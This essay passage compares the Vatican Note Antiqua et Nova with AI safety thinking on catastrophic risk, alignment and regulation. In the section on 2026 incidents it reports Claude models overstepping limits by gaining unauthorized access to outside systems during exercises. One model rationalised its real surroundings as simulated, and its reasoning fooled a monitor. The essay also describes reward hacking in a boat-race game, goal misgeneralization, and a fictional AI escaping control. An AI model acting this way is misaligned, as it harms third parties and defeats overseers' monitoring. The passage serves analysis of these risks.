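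Grba's summary is hostile and leaves out that the loss must be permanent, but the objection identifies a real difference between Bostrom's view and the Note's. Suppose people live in peace for the next million years with the medicine of 2026, raise children, write music and die at about 85. On Bostrom's 2002 view, this would be an existential catastrophe if nothing could ever change it. The dicasteries measure a person's perfection "by the depth of their charity" (¶116), and by that measure these people might lack nothing essential. They might still have neglected a duty, because the dicasteries also hold that God calls people to develop their scientific and technical abilities (¶25).

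Transhumanists do not necessarily want to rush. The Commission attributes to the movement the slogan that everything technology can do must be done (¶54), but Bostrom argued nearly the opposite in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He reasoned that if the future could be enormously good, reducing the risk of losing it by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

The best-known attack on these roots comes from a 2024 paper in First Monday by the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres. They trace the drive to build AGI to a "bundle" of seven overlapping movements they call TESCREAL, in which the T stands for transhumanism and the L for longtermism, the view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority. They argue that the bundle grew out of Anglo-American eugenics and still carries its prejudices, and that AGI companies talk of "safety"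 to avoid accountability for present harms. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks rather than AGI.

Transhumanism does have a historical link to eugenics, since the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a leading member of Britain's Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres also share Leo's fear that some lives will come to count for less. But an idea's origins cannot show that it is false, and the ideologies they group together as "TESCREAL" are only loosely connected. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative, and points out that effective altruists, who try to do the most good they can with their money and careers, often worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism.

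Many other people who fear an AI catastrophe have no interest in living forever or uploading themselves. Stuart Russell's argument about machines that pursue the wrong objective does not depend on any view about human enhancement, and neither do the warnings of Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI.

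## How does the Note's view of catastrophic risk differ from that of AI safety researchers?

Antiqua et Nova takes the possibility of an AI catastrophe seriously, but it mostly describes people causing one, with weapons or out of malice. AI safety researchers worry about that too, but many also worry that a system could pursue a goal its makers never wanted, even if nobody built it as a weapon or misused it. The Note comes close to describing this danger in ¶45 but never connects it with human extinction.

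### Where the danger comes from

The Note discusses existential risk in ¶101, after a paragraph on lethal autonomous weapons, which find and strike targets without direct human intervention. It says there is only "a small step" from machines that kill precisely on their own to machines capable of large-scale destruction. It reports that some AI researchers therefore fear for the survival of whole regions or of humanity, and adds that this danger "demands serious attention".

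There is a reasonable argument that the step from precise autonomous weapons to mass killing is small. Stuart Russell has long warned that these weapons could become weapons of mass destruction, because one person could launch a million of them if none needed an operator. The argument doesn't extend to human extinction, though, and it is not the main reason safety researchers talk about existential risk.

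In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares tell a fictional story in which the disaster starts at an ordinary AI company, with a system called Sable that is working on mathematics. Sable develops goals its makers never intended, escapes their control and eventually uses a pathogen against humanity. It does this as a means to an end, which doesn't require it to hate anyone. The weapon appears late in the story, and a treaty on killer drones would have changed very little.

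The International AI Safety Report, written by about a hundred experts and chaired by Yoshua Bengio, separates the dangers more clearly than the Note does. Its second edition, from February 2026, divides them into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and effects on society as a whole. The experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is, so the report does not endorse Yudkowsky and Soares's position.

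The first edition came out in the same week as the Note. Future of Being Human's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025) treated the two documents as "puzzle pieces" of a larger picture. However, the Note's discussion of catastrophic risk leaves out malfunctions.

### Is misuse the more pressing danger?

In ¶102 the dicasteries call the risks they have just described "theoretical" and say that the "more immediate and pressing concern" is people with malicious intentions. They are right that misuse is already happening. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm, including surveillance, fraud and biological misuse.

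Some computer scientists would also put the theoretical risks second. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They expect organisations to be slow to give important powers to systems that have not proved reliable. They also doubt that alignment can prevent misuse, since a model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a shop from a fraudster. The defence has to come later, for example in the recipient's spam filter. Unlike the Note, they give at least as much weight to harms that require no malicious actor, such as growing inequality, as to misuse.

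But a danger that isn't "immediate" can still be "pressing" if, for example, it is ten years off and the protection against it takes ten years to build. Many safety researchers see alignment in roughly this way. The dicasteries support their ranking with history, arguing that past atrocities give "clear warnings" about what people might do with AI. Those atrocities are a good reason to fear misuse, but they are a poor basis for comparing it with extinction because human extinction has no precedent.

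Describing AI systems that escape people's control as "theoretical" was fair in January 2025 but is less so now, at least for small-scale versions of the problem.

### Goals that nobody assigned

*Antiqua et Nova* acknowledges in ¶45 that AI systems sometimes "follow paths that humans cannot reconstruct", and that people's ability to control them "may effectively diminish" as the systems learn more independently. But it also says that these systems "ultimately pursue goals that humans have assigned to them". If so, people set the goals and only have to worry about how the systems pursue them.

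Two experiments with video games show where this assurance holds and where it fails. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points, which players earn by hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same few targets each time they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, yet it scored about 20 per cent more than human players. The assurance in ¶45 holds here because people had assigned the goal of scoring points, though they had done so carelessly.

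The second case is harder for the Note. Langosco and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program on a game in which a character has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the program often ignored it and still ran to the far right, a goal nobody had assigned. The researchers had correctly set the reward for getting the coin, but running right had earned exactly the same reward during training, so nothing in the training favoured one goal over the other.

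Yudkowsky and Soares think something similar happened to human beings. Natural selection favoured ancestors who liked sweet food because it was rich in energy, but their descendants invented sucralose, which is sweet and provides almost no energy. On their view, people who train a superintelligence will be just as bad at predicting what goals it will end up with. That is a big extrapolation from the coin experiment and an analogy with evolution. Language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, much of it about right and wrong, which may bring their goals closer to the intended ones. Still, the coin experiment shows that the sentence in ¶45 is not true of every AI system.

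### The incidents of 2026

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) is a better test of ¶45 because it concerns advanced models and real harm. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. Each model had to find a hidden piece of information in a fictional setting. It was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

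Much of this fits the Note. People had set the goal and left the connection open. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to evade oversight. In July 2026 the company described the first three incidents it had found as closer to operational failures, a description the dicasteries might also have used.

By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and also blamed two faults in the models. One was recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm. The other was biased reasoning, a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing.

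The most worrying case was Claude Mythos 5, which kept stating that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. Anthropic's researchers restarted the model from various points in the record and made the evidence clearer. The model was then more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but it mostly did the same things and stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. The researchers also tested a new monitoring system on the record, which would have missed the incident because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor too.

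The designers chose the system's goal, but not its reckless willingness to harm strangers in pursuit of it. When Anthropic searched through the system's training, it could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning. The Note describes AI systems as "governed by processes established by their designers and programmers" (¶45), but here the designers were studying their own product to find out why it behaved as it did.

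The incidents don't vindicate Yudkowsky and Soares either. As far as anyone can tell, the models were trying to finish an exercise. An older one, Claude Opus 4.7, went ahead with the attack much less often when researchers added hints that nobody had authorized it. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models about 30 per cent. So training can reduce the problem, though 30 per cent is still a lot. Anthropic also admits that its tests before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

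### Responsibility when control fails

The dicasteries regard only human beings as moral agents (¶39), so they hold people responsible for whatever a machine does. They want ultimate responsibility to rest with the people who make decisions using AI, and accountability at every stage (¶44). Under this rule, for example, a bank that refuses someone a loan cannot blame its algorithm.

Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advises the Vatican on AI, applies the rule to law. In *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*, he writes that AI systems must stay "legal objects, never subjects" and that technologists may not use the complexity of what they have made as an excuse. Many safety researchers would agree, including some who think it is an open question whether machines can have minds. A company that could shift the blame onto its model would have less reason to make the model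 safe.

The Claude incidents show that the rule is hard to apply. Anthropic trained the models, an outside partner built the exercises, and a misconfiguration left internet access open. The dicasteries anticipate this sort of difficulty in ¶44, where they acknowledge that it is hard to determine who is responsible when no one can follow how a system reached its result.

If people lost control of an AI system much more capable than they are, knowing who was responsible would not help them regain control. No company could pay for the loss of a country, and no court would exist after human extinction. The prospect of blame also does little to deter people who sincerely believe their system is safe.

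If people answer for everything their machines do, then building a machine they cannot control is already wrong, even if it never hurts anyone. Someone who keeps a tiger in a city flat is likewise at fault before it bites anyone. The Note doesn't draw this conclusion, but Benanti does. He calls the prospect of building uncontrollable systems "morally unacceptable" and opposes building superintelligence without a scientific consensus that people can control it.

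### Wait and respond, or prohibit first?

The Note mostly proposes ordinary regulation. It asks for secure and transparent algorithms and for rules that keep every legal entity accountable (¶46). It wants everyone from individual users and families to governments and international organisations to act "at their proper levels" (¶110). This is the Catholic principle of subsidiarity, that a larger body should not take over what a smaller one can do for itself. The Note also repeats Pope Francis's call to ban the use of lethal autonomous weapons (¶100) and demands a stand against all applications of technology that "inherently threaten human life and dignity" (¶103).

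¶110 also assumes that there will be time to respond after the effects of AI are known. It accepts that people may be unable to predict these effects at the start, and asks for appropriate responses as they "become clearer". This is sensible for chatbots in schools, since a head teacher who sees that one is doing harm can remove it. But it is a bad plan for loss of control, because by the time the effects are clear it may be too late to respond.

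In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, launched the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The statement's web page lists 71,390 signatures. Russell, who signed it, describes it as a demand for adequate safety measures before the technology arrives, not a ban in the usual sense.

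At least one Vatican adviser, Benanti, signed the call for a prohibition. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists him among the notable names. His signature does not commit the pope, and neither the Note nor the encyclical contains such a prohibition.

Benanti had helped to write a very similar condition a few weeks earlier. He was the scientific coordinator of *Our global appeal for peaceful human coexistence and shared responsibility* (2025), which a group meeting in Rome addressed to Leo XIV and other leaders on 12 September. The drafters included Bengio, Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and Abeba Birhane, who is best known for her research on bias in AI training data. They wrote that AI "is already causing significant harm", opposed superintelligence without scientific consensus and public consent, and asked for a binding treaty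 and an oversight body with enforcement powers. So it is possible to put present harms first, as the dicasteries do, and still want a prohibition.

A treaty would be compatible with subsidiarity, since a parish or a family can do nothing about a laboratory on another continent. The *Statement* has a practical weakness. It concerns systems that significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, and a company might learn that its system does this only after building it.

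OpenAI's leaders have proposed limits that would apply earlier and in stages. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve. Altman and Brockman warn that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", as quoted by Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*.

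It is striking that the heads of an AI company wrote this, but they also call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Their proposal begins with an agreement among the leading companies, whereas the *Statement* would give the public a veto. The dicasteries already had serious ethical concerns about a few powerful companies controlling so much of AI (¶53), and they would probably not want those companies to set the limits alone.

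### Leo's encyclical and its critics

Leo XIV goes further than the Note in ¶106–110 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, where he asks for slower development and says that AI must be "disarmed". He explained the word in his address presenting the encyclical, printed in the Vatican's *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). He compared the task to nuclear disarmament and spoke of freeing AI from ways of thinking that make it "an instrument of domination, exclusion and death". He also wants AI to serve everyone, as nuclear energy should, so he doesn't mean that people should dismantle it.

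In the same paragraphs, Leo judges alignment insufficient if only a few people choose the values. A system that faithfully obeyed six people would be a technical success, but it might still make everyone else their subjects. Altman and Brockman also think that alignment is not enough, but they fear a system that nobody can understand, whereas Leo fears the people it would obey.

The encyclical is a step back in another respect, because Leo never mentions AGI or superintelligence and does not discuss whether AI could cause human extinction. Levin, in *Pope Leo's First AI Encyclical*, found the absence of AGI surprising. Olle Häggström, in *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, calls the silence on misaligned superintelligence "bizarre" in a document that covers so many other risks. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *RTMH*, traces the silence to ¶99, where Leo denies that AI systems understand what they produce.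 In his view, Leo implies there that AI will always be a mere tool, and so never has to discuss existential risk. Mowshowitz may well be right about the encyclical, but it is possible to deny that AI understands and still discuss existential risk. In the Note, the dicasteries deny just as firmly that AI can think, and they still mention the risk.

Another theory, from a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *RTMH*, is that a pope cannot easily fit an AI takeover into the Christian expectation of the Second Coming. But the Note is based on the same theology, and it accepts that humanity's survival could be at stake (¶101).

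Safety writers have published very little about the Note itself. The clearest verdict is a passing remark in Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* (2026), which cites the Note as proof that the Vatican "has done better before" because it at least discussed AGI and catastrophic risk. The praise is deserved but limited, since that discussion is only a few sentences long. Field (2026), however, thinks there were good reasons for Leo to leave the subject out (*The Pope isn’t AGI-pilled*).

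Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who spoke at the launch, was friendlier than most of these critics. He said AI companies work under incentives that "can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing" (quoted in Wagman, 2026, *Pope and Anthropic agree AI companies cannot govern alone*). His role at such a company makes this useful support for Leo's view that the industry needs outside control. According to Transformer, Olah also spoke more clearly than the pope about the need to share AI's wealth across the world. Mowshowitz reports that Olah endorsed the encyclical but disagreed with ¶99.

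Leo has since said more about the danger in public than he put in the encyclical. By September 2026 there was a loud debate about pausing AI, but Leo had been talking about a pause long before it, as Wysocki (2026) points out in *What Pope Leo has said about an 'A.I. pause'*. On 28 September, flying home from France, he told journalists that he could still "sleep at night" but cautioned them against dismissing warnings about the risks to humanity, according to The Dialog's *Pope Leo says AI concerns are real* (2026). Dulle (2026) reports in *Pope Leo is not 'in panic mode' about an A.I. catastrophe* that he was not "in panic mode" but added that "we can't just sit back".
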